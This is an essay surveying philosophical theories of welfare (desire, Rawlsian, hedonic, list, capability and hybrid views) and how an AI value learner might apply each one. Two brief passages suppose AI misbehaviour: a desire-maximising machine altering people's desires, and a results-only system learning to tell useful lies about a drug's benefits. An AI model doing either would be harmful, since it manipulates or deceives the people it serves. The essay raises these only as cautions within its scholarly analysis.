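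Heathwood also uses the example of a smoker, a man who spends a month quitting. He craves cigarettes all day but chooses not to smoke because he knows they cause cancer. He would say the month was dreadful, yet judged by his behavioural desires it was good, because he got what he most wanted at every moment. On Heathwood's theory, the month is bad for him, because the cigarettes attract him and abstaining does not. It may still be worth enduring for the sake of later years, but if he dies of an unrelated aneurysm on the last day, he would have been better off smoking.

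The same reasoning could change the sum for the woman with the child. If she has only resolved to stay healthy, and the prospect does not appeal to her, the wish's weight of 2 drops out. The case against the cigarette then depends more on the later desires that illness would frustrate, such as wanting to climb the stairs without stopping for breath. To estimate her good, a learner would need a forecast of her lung health and signs of what appeals to her, including longing, disappointment and what she says when nobody is asking her to justify herself. Behavioural desires are easier to measure, but as Heathwood points out, that does not make a theory of welfare true.

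### Desires for other people and other things

People want many things that seem to have nothing to do with their own welfare. In another of Parfit's examples, someone talks to a stranger on a train, learns that he is ill and comes to want him to recover. He does recover, but she never hears of it. The satisfied desire counts in her favor under F, yet it is hard to believe that her life has gone better. Philosophers call this the scope problem. Barrett points out that telling her about the recovery does not solve the problem. Giving her more information or better reasoning does not solve it either, since a perfectly informed person can still want a stranger to get well.

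Suppose a woman gives away a huge sum because, on balance, that is what she most wants to do. The philosopher Mark Overvold pointed out in 1980 that if satisfying her strongest desires is what benefits her, she has acted in her own interest and sacrificed nothing.

Some desire theorists reply by counting only desires about the person's own life. This rules out too much, as Heathwood objects, because a devoted fan does seem better off when her team wins. Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that logically could not happen unless the person existed at the time. That excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery, but it includes a desire to do one's duty, which can require a person to sacrifice everything.

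Barrett's solution is to count a desire only if the person has it for her own sake. Philosophers usually treat desire as a relation between a person, an object and a strength, which Barrett writes as D(A, x, s). But a father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the person, object and strength can be the same in both cases. Barrett concludes that something else must differ, so he adds a target t, the one for whose sake the person wants the thing, which gives D(A, x, s, t).

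The account would be circular if wanting something for a person's sake just meant wanting it because it is good for her. Barrett replies that we can want something for a person's sake without thinking it good for them. A parent can want a dissolute son to become virtuous, for the son's sake, while admitting that virtue would make him worse off. The example is persuasive, and it makes wanting something for a person's sake a psychological fact rather than a hidden judgement about welfare. But Barrett thinks this fact is basic, so he offers a learner no simpler description of what to look for.

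The smoker's scores depend on whom her wish to set an example is meant to benefit. If she wants to set an example entirely for her child's sake, the wish does not count towards her own welfare, so smoking scores 3 − 2 = +1 and abstaining scores −1. If half the weight of the wish is for her own sake, smoking scores 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and abstaining also scores 0. She might say the same things to her child and smoke the same number of cigarettes in all these cases.

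Heathwood instead explains sacrifice by what attracts a person. Suppose two friends have one slice of pizza left, and each badly wants it but hides this. One says she couldn't eat another thing, lets the other have it, and never regrets it. If only eating the slice herself really appealed to her, she made a sacrifice. If she would have felt guilty eating it and loves seeing her friend enjoy it, giving it away may have been better for her. Barrett would also ask for whose sake she wanted her friend to have it. If it was purely for her friend's, that desire would not bear on her own welfare, even if she was delighted to see it satisfied, though she might separately want to feel that delight for her own sake. An observer who saw only her choice could not tell these cases apart.

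### Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences

A defender might respond to the many difficulties with idealised desires by idealising less. Fumagalli distinguishes theories that count whatever preferences people happen to have from ideal theories, which count the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited reasoning power. He defends a middle position that counts informed preferences, which he defines as those a person can form from accurate information and considered judgement. These preferences need not be completely informed or perfectly consistent, and how much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice.

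Robert Sugden and other economists object that such theories assume an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences inside each person whose choices are inconsistent, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one. Fumagalli replies that the conditions apply to preferences however they arose. He cites Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which compares options without assuming that people have a complete hidden ranking.

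He is also fairly optimistic about working out people's informed preferences. Inconsistencies are rarely so widespread that economists have no usable evidence, and experiments show that people often revise circular choices once they notice the circularity. Economists can use hypothetical choices, eye-tracking data on whether a buyer looked at an option, and factual questions that test whether she understood it. Where the evidence conflicts, a range may be good enough. If someone would pay $4 for a mug under one description and $6 under another, an economist can still say that its value to her is between $4 and $6. An AI system could use all these methods, though such a range would not help much with the smoker if it ran from −1 to +1.

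Critics also complain that economists use "preference" to mean several different things, including patterns of choice and mental attitudes. Fumagalli allows different conceptions for different purposes. That may be harmless in a model of demand, but Heathwood's cases show that whether Gosling's afternoon or the month without cigarettes went well can depend on which conception we use.

The most important objection to the constitutive claim is that satisfying even a well-informed preference might be only a sign of welfare. Fumagalli replies that people's informed preferences often concern their own lives, and that rival theories face disputed cases too. He adds that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". This last argument supports only the evidential claim if someone can measure the payoffs independently of preferences, and it gives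 no independent reason to accept the theory if preferences define the payoffs. His stronger point is that Hausman's evidential account also needs some view of welfare.

### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) brought idealised preference into discussions of AI with a story about a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that handing over box A would not really help Fred, who would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. He calls what Fred wants in this fuller sense Fred's volition. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would choose under better conditions.

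Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by acting on the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. This is roughly what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It goes beyond informed desire by counting people's wishes about what kind of person to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Similarly, if the smoker wishes she had no craving, an extrapolation might remove the craving's weight of 3 and score abstaining at +4.

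He offered three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. The smoker who has already paid for a course to help her quit would probably agree at once that she wants to stop, so the distance is short in her case. A learner could check this extrapolation by asking her, unlike the verdict of an ideal adviser.

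Extrapolating far from people's present desires calls for more caution. If there were an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not urging everyone to fill their lives with them. When one person judges what another wants, he would allow only short extrapolations. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, because people are too ready to meddle in others' lives for their own good. Yudkowsky does not think the same rule suits a genie, because a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would not really be helping him.

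Yudkowsky warned that his thinking had moved on within days of writing the essay and that he might scrap the idea the following year. He also intended the idea as a way to decide what a powerful AI should do, and his concept of volition covers everything people care about, including strangers, justice and the distant future. Even a perfect extrapolation would therefore not solve the scope problem. It might show that the smoker, on reflection, wants to give her savings to a hospital, but not that the gift would be good for her.

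Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, connected the proposal to the philosophical literature, citing Brandt, Railton and Sobel. They tested moral theories by imagining that an enormously powerful machine applied each one literally, and worried that a machine told to maximise satisfied desires might alter the desires if that were easier than satisfying them. Extrapolated values seemed more promising to them because reflection might remove contradictions, leave room for moral progress and bring different people's values closer together. They left open which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to extrapolate, how far those values would converge, and whether a computer could carry out the process without doing unacceptable harm.

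They also suggested that a learner might look to the brain's planning system. Neuroscientists distinguish this valuation system, which plans towards goals, from an older one that repeats whatever worked before. If choices are inconsistent because habit interferes with planning, researchers might be able to extract a consistent utility function from the planning system alone. This comes close to the inner rational agent that Sugden doubts, and Fumagalli's reply does not protect it, because his defence does without such an agent. The smoker's case also raises a doubt, because her planning can serve her craving. Habit may explain the cigarette she lights without thinking, but she is planning when she crosses town at midnight to find an open shop.

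Muehlhauser and Helm see an advantage in extrapolated values because they might be simpler and more consistent than people's present values, and so easier to build into a machine. That would help engineers, but it is no reason to think that satisfying the simpler values would be better for the person.

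## Rawls on desires, life plans and moral neutrality

The American political philosopher John Rawls objected to utilitarians who count every desire, but not to defining a person's good by her desires. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised edition; first published 1971), he accepts that a person's good is the satisfaction of rational desire but rejects the further claim that a society is just when it produces the greatest total of satisfaction.

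A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a bigger gain later. On Rawls's reading, utilitarians apply the same rule to a whole society, as if one person's gain could make up for another's loss. His best-known objection is that this ignores the distinction between persons. He also objects to which desires utilitarians count. If people enjoy discriminating against others, a classical utilitarian has to count that enjoyment according to its intensity, like any other. The utilitarian may still want to suppress discrimination, but only because doing so increases total satisfaction.

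Rawls describes a majority who abhor certain religious or sexual practices so intensely that the mere thought of them causes anger. Suppose that 950 people in a town of 1,000 each have a desire of weight 1 to see a small religion banned, and that the other 50 each have a desire of weight 10 to practise it. A ban satisfies desires with a total weight of 950 and frustrates desires with a total weight of 500, although the worshippers injure nobody. A utilitarian can reply that freedom produces more satisfaction in the long run. That may be true, but the worshippers' liberty would still depend on a calculation of total satisfaction.

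Rawls gives the 950 desires no weight against the worshippers' liberty. He asks what principles people would agree to in an imagined "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own class, talents, religion and aims from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* summarises the two principles he thinks they would choose. The first guarantees equal basic rights and liberties, and the second guarantees fair opportunities and a minimum of income and other all-purpose means. Someone who might turn out to belong to the small religion has good reason to insist on equal liberty. Having agreed to it, nobody can later press a desire that would violate it, because, in Rawls's words, "the interests requiring the violation of justice have no value".

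Utilitarians can instead remove some desires before adding up the rest. Harsanyi does this, and London Review of Books' *Human Welfare* quotes his list of desires to exclude: "sadism, envy, resentment or malice". This may save the worshippers, but it would not protect liberty in general. Suppose that closing a polling station would save 950 taxpayers a little money, a gain of 1 to each, and would leave the other 50 residents unable to vote, a loss of 10 to each. Nobody is malicious, but the total gain from closing it is still larger than the total loss, 950 to 500. Rawls would keep the station open because the vote is one of the equal liberties, even if the 50 hardly cared about voting. He calls this the priority of the right over the good.

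### The rational plan of life

Rawls defines "good" in three stages. First, a good watch has the features that it is rational to want in a watch, such as keeping accurate time and not being too heavy. Second, a watch is good for a particular person if it has the features that it is rational for her to want, given her circumstances and aims. The third stage adds the requirement that her aims themselves be rational, which they are if they have a place in the plan of life that is rational for her. This plan determines her good.

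To be rational, a person's life plan must be consistent with the principles of rational choice. Among the plans that are, it must be the one she would choose with what Rawls calls full deliberative rationality, which is careful reflection in which she knows the relevant facts and imagines what carrying out each plan would be like. The plan settles her broad and lasting aims and leaves the rest until she knows more, much as she can be sure she will want dinner next year without knowing what she will order.

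Some of the principles are nearly beyond dispute. She should achieve her aims using as few resources as possible. If she can do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome, and something else as well, she should go to Paris. If she prefers a Titian to a Tintoretto, she should choose a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of the Titian and a 40% chance of the Tintoretto over one with the chances reversed. She should not care less about a year merely because it is in the future. But these principles often leave her with several plans to choose from, and then Rawls thinks she has to judge for herself how much she wants each thing.

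The principles that settled the trip to Paris cannot settle the smoker's choice, because a life with cigarettes and a life without them each contain something the other lacks. Rawls would have her form a plan that gives time and energy to each desire according to its intensity and how far it helps her other aims, and weeds out desires that undermine other activities. He would also have her ask where each desire came from, since some arise from accidental associations or earlier deprivation. If she realises that she started smoking to impress friends she no longer likes, cigarettes may seem less important to her. A desire with an unfortunate origin can still be rational if it fits her plan, so the woman who has weighed the danger and decided to smoke may be living by a rational plan.

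The definition is harder to apply to the woman who has spent five years trying to stop smoking, because Rawls assumes that the person choosing a plan can stick to it and resist temptation. If she had that ability, she might plan to give up smoking but keep a packet in the house for guests. Because she lacks it, she would do better to have no cigarettes in the house. A value learner that worked out the first plan and acted on it would make her life worse.

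The principle behind the choice of Paris, which Rawls calls inclusiveness, also causes trouble when applied to a whole life. It favours a plan that develops and satisfies all the aims of another plan and at least one more. Parfit's harmless, freely supplied drug seems to provide such an additional aim. Rawls supports the principle partly by supposing that a person's happiness depends on the proportion of her aims that she achieves. Someone who achieves 7 of her 10 aims would raise the proportion from 70% to about 73% by acquiring the addiction and satisfying it. If she also wants to be free of addictions, the new plan is no longer more inclusive, because it frustrates that aim. But if she has no view about addiction, the principle recommends the drug. Rawls's other argument for inclusiveness, that people enjoy using more of their abilities, does not support taking an injection.

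Rawls also holds that a person should be able to affirm her rational plan at every stage of her life, and he compares her earlier and later selves to people with claims on one another. This partly answers Raibley's worry that someone might rank lives differently at 18, 50 and 85, because it rules out a plan that she would reproach herself at 50 for having followed at 18. But if her rankings differ too much, there may be no plan she would affirm at all three ages.

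A perfect account of a person's rational plan might still not describe her welfare. Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Rawls separates interests in the self, which are egoistic, from interests of the self, which can include religious convictions and concern for others. The mother who works nights for her daughter may be carrying out a rational plan with complete success without being better off herself, so the scope problem affects plans as well as single desires.

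### A morally neutral definition

The definition sets no moral limit on what counts as good. A good assassin is one with the skills it is rational to want in an assassin, and Rawls points out that calling him good in this sense does not require approving of killing. Calling a person's aims rational is morally neutral in the same way, because consistency, information and careful thought do not guarantee concern for others.

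Rawls needs this neutrality. The people in the original position have to want something, or they would have no basis for choosing between principles of justice. But if he described their good in terms of justice, he would be assuming the principles they are supposed to choose. So he starts with what he calls the thin theory of the good, which relies only on rationality and general facts about people. Once the principles are in place, he moves to the full theory, in which rational plans have to be consistent with justice.

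Rawls concludes that rationality alone cannot be the basis of the right. The landlord who enjoys turning away tenants of another race might make no mistake of fact or logic, and he might choose the same plan after the most careful thought. The principles of rational choice also leave many plans open, so if a just society were the one that best fulfilled its members' plans, the tenants' liberty could depend on which rational plan the landlords happened to adopt. Rawls avoids this by deriving the right from an agreement in which nobody can tailor the principles to his own plan.

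Rawls's two theories seem to differ about the landlord's own good. Turning tenants away can be good for him on the thin theory, but on the full theory his plan is not eligible and the pleasure has no value. Rawls might mean that the pleasure does not benefit the landlord at all, or only that it gives him no claim on anyone else. Some of his wording supports the stronger reading, since he says that principles of justice limit which satisfactions have value. But he also says that someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty "has no claim whatever to this enjoyment", which fits the weaker reading. The weaker reading is easier to defend, because it is hard to see how the tenants' rights could make the landlord's evening any less pleasant or successful for him.

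### The man who counts blades of grass

The definition leaves open what people will plan to do with their lives. Rawls connects it to familiar goods such as friendship, knowledge and meaningful work by adding a psychological generalisation he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things being equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and they enjoy it more as the ability grows or the activity becomes more complex. For example, someone who can play chess and draughts equally well will usually prefer chess.

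Rawls describes chains of activities in which each activity uses all the skills of the one before and some more. People tend to move up a chain until the effort of learning outweighs the extra enjoyment, or until they need the time for something else. That is why hardly anyone makes an elaborate ritual of tying shoelaces, though a prisoner with empty days might. As evidence, he cites the play of children and some animals, and he suggests that natural selection would have favoured creatures with this tendency. He admits that the principle describes only a tendency, which fear of failure or other inclinations can outweigh, so it is hard to refute with examples of people who would rather watch television than learn the cello.

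To show that his definition does not depend on the principle, Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls would first look for another explanation, for example that the man counts grass to avoid people because of some early unhappiness. But if it is the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepts that a plan centred on counting grass is good for him.

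Philosophers disagree about whether Rawls should have accepted this. Heathwood's theory supports him, since counting grass genuinely appeals to the man. But Susan Wolf holds that a meaningful life requires attraction to things that merit it, which suggests that the man's life lacks something however much he enjoys it. An objective list theorist could say that it lacks knowledge or friendship. Roger Crisp, who retells the story with a Harvard mathematician in an encyclopedia entry on wellbeing, thinks people disagree about the case because their most basic convictions differ.

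Rawls's version is easier to accept because the man enjoys counting grass. A hedonist can agree that counting is good for him, so the example does not support desire theories over pleasure theories. A man who counted grass without enjoyment, because on reflection he wanted the total, would be a harder test for desire theories. Rawls also says that the man cannot change, which rules out any better life we might have wished for him. Elsewhere, Rawls allows that the best plan open to someone may still be bad by some ideal standard. A critic can therefore agree that the man should count grass but deny that his life is going well.

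A value learner that applied the Aristotelian Principle as a strict rule would treat counting grass as a mistake and might steer the man toward a more complex activity, such as chess. One that looked only at his behaviour would help him count, even if he was counting to avoid people and would have been happier with friends. Rawls's definition distinguishes a man who counts for pleasure from one who counts to avoid people, but only because it depends on what each would choose if he understood himself.

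### Bare persons and primary goods

To share out income or opportunities fairly, a society needs some way to compare how well off people are. Rawls, in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, an essay published in 1982 in the collection edited by Sen and Williams, objects to the utilitarian approach in economics, which assumes that all rational members of society pursue a single common good. One way to give this idea a precise form is to suppose that everyone shares a ranking of whole lives, including the tastes and aims of whoever leads them:

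S(x, a)

Here x stands for a person's circumstances, a for her aims, tastes and character, and S for the satisfaction that someone described by a would get from x.

The mother who works nights might have a score of 50. If she cared less about her daughter's career and more about television, the same circumstances might score 70. Since she is supposed to share the ranking, she ought to want to change in this way. Rawls calls people who think this way "bare persons", ready to exchange any loyalty or conviction for one that promises more satisfaction. He objects that people with settled aims do not see their lives like this. The mother judges possible lives partly by what happens to her daughter, and would regard caring less about her daughter as a loss even if she ended up more satisfied.

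A utilitarian can reply that S is only a measure. A nurse can judge that one patient is in more pain than another without supposing that either would like to change places. This is a fair reply if S measures something like pleasure, which has the same meaning in both lives. It is less convincing if S measures the satisfaction of desires, because the utilitarian then has to explain why 70 by the second woman's desires is better than 50 by the mother's. The mother's present desires do not support that comparison. If she wants to go on caring about her daughter, the sum F would count the frustration of that desire against the change. The argument about bare persons therefore applies to scores that compare different sets of desires, and has less force against a score based on a person's existing desires.

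Rawls instead compares people by their shares of primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life. They include liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social basis of self-respect. In the preface to the first edition of his book, Rawls (1971) says he arrived at the idea while trying to answer Allan Gibbard's objections to an early version of the veil of ignorance. Citizens can check most primary goods fairly easily, unlike satisfaction. A government can find out whether two people have the same legal rights and similar incomes without asking about their views on the purpose of life.

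This measure can ignore large differences in satisfaction. In the 1982 essay, Rawls compares someone content with milk, bread and beans to someone who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If they have equal shares of primary goods, the second person has no claim to more, because Rawls expects citizens to take some responsibility for their aims and adjust them to what they can fairly expect. This is reasonable for a taste in wine, but it would be harsh for someone whose extra costs come from a disability. Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods.

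### Whether primary goods are neutral

In this dispute, "neutral" means favouring no plan of life over another, which is different from setting no moral limits on plans. In 1973 Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel each argued that primary goods are not neutral in this sense. Schwartz described a socialist who believes that a good life consists in developing oneself through work, and that having more than a modest amount of wealth gets in the way. Nagel objected that primary goods are more useful for some plans than for others. They suit people who want to pursue private aims with their own resources better than people who think a good life is possible only in a particular kind of community.

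Rawls answered part of this objection by arguing that nobody has to keep more money than she wants, so people behind the veil of ignorance can safely prefer a larger share. But Schwartz's socialist might also dislike living among people absorbed in getting rich, and giving away her own money would not change that. Nagel's believer has a similar complaint, because freedom of religion lets him join a community of faith but does not make the rest of society share his faith.

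In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls concedes that his original account left it unclear whether primary goods depend only on facts about human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He now says they depend on both. Primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens who can act justly and can form and revise their own idea of a good life. So he no longer needs to claim that every rational person would want more of them whatever else she wants. In his words, they answer to people's needs as citizens "as opposed to their preferences and desires".

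This makes primary goods a better measure for justice but a poor definition of welfare. A raise increases the mother's share of primary goods even if she would rather have had the evening with her daughter. The faults of satisfaction as a public measure don't prove that primary goods should replace it, either. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the argument for primary goods "not compelling", though it treats total utility as only one of many things that morality might require us to maximise.

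### Scoring desires by strength

Suppose a value learner knows only how strong each desire is. The smoker's craving has a weight of 3, so if she also had a wish of weight 3 to learn the piano, the value learner would treat the two alike. In Rawls's account of a plan they are very different, because learning the piano develops abilities she can enjoy for decades, while the craving threatens the health that many of her other aims depend on. To follow Rawls, the value learner would have to predict which desires she would encourage if she could see her whole life clearly, using strength as one piece of evidence.

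Correcting the weights is not enough where people's desires conflict. The learner could count the townspeople's desire to ban the religion at a tenth of its strength, so that 950 opponents contribute only 95 against the worshippers' 500. That would protect the worshippers in this town, but 5,001 opponents in a larger one would contribute 500.1, and the learner would favour the ban. Any weight above zero has this result if the majority is large enough. Even a weight of zero would not protect the polling station, because the taxpayers' wish to save money is innocent and the learner has no reason to exclude it. Rawls's view requires a rule about liberties that the learner applies before it adds up any desires, and Gabriel's search for fair principles for AI starts from a similar idea.

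Under such a rule, the learner can accurately record that a ban would please the townspeople and still refuse to act on their desires. When a choice concerns only one person's life, Rawls treats other people's judgements of her good as advice, leaving aside cases of paternalism. A household system that estimated that the smoker's rational plan contains no cigarettes could tell her so if she asked, but the estimate alone would not entitle it to hide the packet.

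## Criteria of wellbeing that do not rest on preference

Rawls accepted that a life spent counting blades of grass could be good for a man, because it was the life he would rationally plan. Other theorists would ignore his plans and judge his life by, for example, how it feels to him, whether he is satisfied with it, what it contains, or what else he could have done. An AI system built on any of these criteria would have to measure something other than his choices, which would be at most evidence of his wellbeing.

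### Pleasure, pain and experienced utility

Hedonists can easily explain why the ill stranger's recovery does not benefit the woman who met him on the train. She never hears of it, so it doesn't change her experience. They can also explain why colic is bad for a baby, even though the baby has no plans and no opinion of its life.

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life. Hedonists can fairly reply that this refusal shows only what people want, and that hedonism does not imply that they want only pleasure. The reply is weaker against the judgement, which many people also make, that a life in the tank would be worse for the person living it.

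The psychologist Daniel Kahneman separated decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels while it is happening. Given a record of how someone feels at every moment, an observer could add it up:

E = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is positive when the moment is pleasant, negative when unpleasant and zero when neutral. Suppose a medical treatment hurts at −6 for ten minutes, so that E is −60. Adding five milder minutes at −2 lowers E to −70. But Kahneman found that people's memories of a painful episode depend heavily on its worst moment and its end, and very little on its length. The patient may therefore remember the longer treatment as milder and ask for it next time, and a system that learned from her request would give her the treatment with more total pain.

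A machine could measure a person's experienced utility, u(t), by asking how she feels at random moments of the day or by estimating it from her face and voice. The utilities that the Boltzmann formula extracts from choices have no zero point, but experienced utility needs one, since an extra hour at +1 improves a life and an extra hour at −1 makes it worse. The machine would also have to put very different feelings on a single scale, such as those of taking a hot bath and finishing a crossword. Some hedonists say both are pleasant because the person likes each experience as she has it. If they are right, u(t) measures something close to a preference after all, though it concerns her present experience rather than her options.

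### Satisfaction with one's life

L. W. Sumner argued in a 1996 book that a person is doing well if she is satisfied with her life by her own standards and her satisfaction is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. Her standards can include things besides pleasure. For example, a novelist who finds writing miserable can still be glad to be a novelist.

The authenticity condition deals with someone who is happy in her marriage because she doesn't know about her husband's affair. For Sumner, the missing fact matters if learning it would change how she feels about her life, given her own priorities. The autonomy half of the condition is meant to exclude satisfaction that people feel only because they have learned to expect very little.

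Surveys already ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, so a machine would have plenty of data. But many people have no settled view of their life as a whole, and their answers can shift with their mood. People also judge by different standards, so two sisters with much the same health, work and friends might answer 6 and 9 because one compares herself with a richer neighbour. Sumner can accept this, since he wants each sister to judge by her own standards, but it makes their scores hard to compare. The machine would also have to predict how the wife would feel if she knew about the affair, which is the same kind of guess that an informed-desire theory requires.

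### Lists and human nature

People usually want friendship because they think it is good, not the other way round. Objective list theorists accept this order of explanation. Parfit, who gave these theories their name, suggested goods such as knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. In 1980 the legal philosopher John Finnis listed life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Richard Arneson, defending a list theory in 1999, stressed that the items benefit a person whatever her attitude to them.

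Finnis argued that nobody can consistently deny that knowledge is good. Anyone who seriously argues that it isn't must think that this conclusion, at least, is worth knowing. But the argument shows only that the person arguing values some knowledge, not that knowledge benefits someone who has no interest in it.

Critics object that the lists of goods look arbitrary. Finnis includes religion and Parfit's examples do not, and it is unclear how to decide whether it belongs. A machine would need the right list, a way to test whether a person has each good, and a way to handle conflicts between goods. Conflicts would be especially hard to handle if Finnis is right that the basic goods share no common scale, because the machine would then have no total score to maximise.

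Perfectionists try to explain what belongs on the list by appealing to human nature. Thomas Hurka (1993) argues that a good human life develops our physical powers and our theoretical and practical reason, but he denies that this is an account of welfare. Richard Kraut does apply the idea to welfare in *What Is Good and Why* (2007), where he holds that people flourish by developing and exercising their physical, cognitive, emotional, sensory and social powers, and enjoying it. We already judge a child's life partly this way, since a child who never learned to talk would be badly off even if she were cheerful.

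According to Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, people tend to enjoy using their developed abilities. Perfectionists count the use of those abilities as part of what is good, so they can object to a life spent counting grass. But people are also naturally capable of cruelty and revenge, and perfectionists who exclude these because they are bad are relying on some other standard. Pain is also a problem, because a headache seems bad for someone even on a day when she has no need to use her abilities.

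If wellbeing consists in developing human abilities, as perfectionists hold, an AI would have to track what people can do before and after it helps them. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay gets what she wanted and may enjoy the free evening, but a perfectionist would judge the help by whether she can now write an essay herself.

### What people are able to do and be

Amartya Sen objected to Rawls that people differ in what they can do with the same goods, so he proposed measuring their real freedom to do things instead. Suppose two women each have $2,000 a month. One spends $60 on a bus pass. The other uses a wheelchair and spends $500 on adapted transport. She also can't get into the town library, because it has steps and no ramp, and no plausible raise would change that. The two women have the same income and legal rights, but the second has much less real freedom to move around,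 read and meet people.

Sen calls the things a person does and is, such as being well fed or taking part in local life, her functionings. Her capability is the set of functionings within her reach. In a simplified version of his notation,

Q = { f(x) : x ∈ X, f ∈ F }

X is the set of resources a person can obtain. Each f is a way of turning resources into functionings, and F contains the ways open to her, given her body and surroundings. If she uses a wheelchair, a ramp at the library adds to F without adding resources to X.

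Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person who is fasting could have eaten more. To tell them apart, an AI system would need information about the options each person had. It would also need a way to identify which capabilities matter, since the freedom to choose among forty washing powders matters little. Sen leaves the choice of capabilities to public discussion. Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, emotions, affiliation and play, and asks governments to bring everyone up to a threshold in each.

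Capability is a persuasive measure of what a society owes its members, but it is incomplete as a definition of welfare. Two people with identical options can lead very different lives, and one of them may be miserable. Sen allows for this by distinguishing the wellbeing a person achieves from her freedom to achieve it.

### A good that leaves its owner cold

Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for a person must connect with something she would find attractive or compelling, at least if she were rational and aware of the facts. Otherwise her good would be alien to her. He tried to meet this condition with his ideal adviser account. Pleasure and satisfaction usually meet it easily. Objective-list theories and perfectionism are much more likely to fail it, because both allow something to benefit a person who would never care about it.

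Ines, a hypothetical clock repairer, enjoys her work, has friends, sleeps well and rates her life at 9 out of 10. She has no interest in astronomy, and would have none however much she learned about it. Her household assistant recites facts about distant galaxies to her, and she remembers them. If knowledge is good for people whatever their attitude to it, the assistant has made her life a little better, but Railton's condition implies that it has not. Railton seems right about Ines. The case would be less clear if the example were friendship instead of knowledge, since nobody can have a friend without caring about someone.

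A list theorist can point to a man with severe depression who cares about nothing. His daughter's love may still be good for him. Railton can reply that her love would engage the man if he recovered, but Railton then has to explain why depression distorts the man's attitudes while Ines's boredom with galaxies does not distort hers.

Hybrid theorists combine the two ideas. Parfit suggested at the end of his discussion that neither pleasure nor the items on a list may be worth much alone, and that what is good for someone is to have worthwhile things while strongly wanting them. Robert Adams and Shelly Kagan later defended versions based on enjoying what is excellent or good. One simple way to write such a view is

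W = Σ eᵢ vᵢ

where eᵢ is how much the person enjoys item i and vᵢ is how much the item is worth. If Ines enjoys clock repair at 8 and it is worth 5, it contributes 40. If astronomy is worth 9 but she enjoys it at 0, it contributes nothing. A theory that simply added worth and enjoyment would credit her with 9 for the galaxies.

The formula gives the right result for the recital. It would also let the assistant offer her one look through a telescope, in case she enjoyed it. It does worse with the man who counts grass. If counting is worth nothing, the formula implies that his greatest pleasure adds nothing to his life, which is hard to believe. A hybrid theorist could add simple enjoyment to the list of worthwhile things, but that moves the theory back toward hedonism. Severe pain also needs separate treatment, because it is bad for someone whether or not its object is worthless. A machine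 would have to estimate v as well as e, and Railton's condition limits what can count as Ines's good but doesn't determine what clock repair is worth.

### Two proposals from 2026

In May 2026, researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere proposed in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They group theories of wellbeing into hedonic, desire-based, objective list and perfectionist families. They decline to choose among these families, which they expect to reinforce one another. For instance, developing virtues helps people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness.

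This works when the theories agree, but they conflict in the cases of Ines and the galaxies. For such cases, *Positive Alignment* relies on consent. Users and communities should decide what a system pursues, and someone may prefer a system that simply follows instructions. A user can also authorise a system to align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals. For example, the smoker could tell her assistant at breakfast to refuse any order for cigarettes that evening.

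Setting the goal therefore still depends on someone's preference, which raises again the problem that Bernheim and Rangel left open. If the smoker withdraws her instruction at nine in the evening, the assistant has to decide which of her choices has authority, and an appeal to consent can't settle that. The paper does suggest measures other than preference, including changes in a user's mood and loneliness over time, and whether she can later do alone what the system helped her to do. These measures come from different theories of welfare and could conflict for the same user.

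Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, are more hostile to preferences because they think that even coherent and locally accepted ones often damage the societies that hold them. They cite UNICEF figures showing that roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A system that copied local opinion would endorse the practice wherever most people did.

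One proposal is to hold all AI systems to a fixed minimum standard. The objective would be competence, tested by results, such as whether a medical recommendation improves health. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness would constrain how a system may pursue that objective. Honesty is a constraint because, on this view, a system judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies. For example, exaggerating a drug's benefits can make patients more likely to take it.

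Kazeev and Phan say that each part of the floor is judged against something other than approval, such as reality or outcomes. They don't offer it as a full theory of the good. They say the user's goal determines which outcome counts, and that when the goal is contested, choosing it is a legitimate matter of values. The definition of success therefore still depends on preference. For example, a competent and honest assistant could tell the smoker the truth about her lungs and then help her find the cheapest cigarettes.

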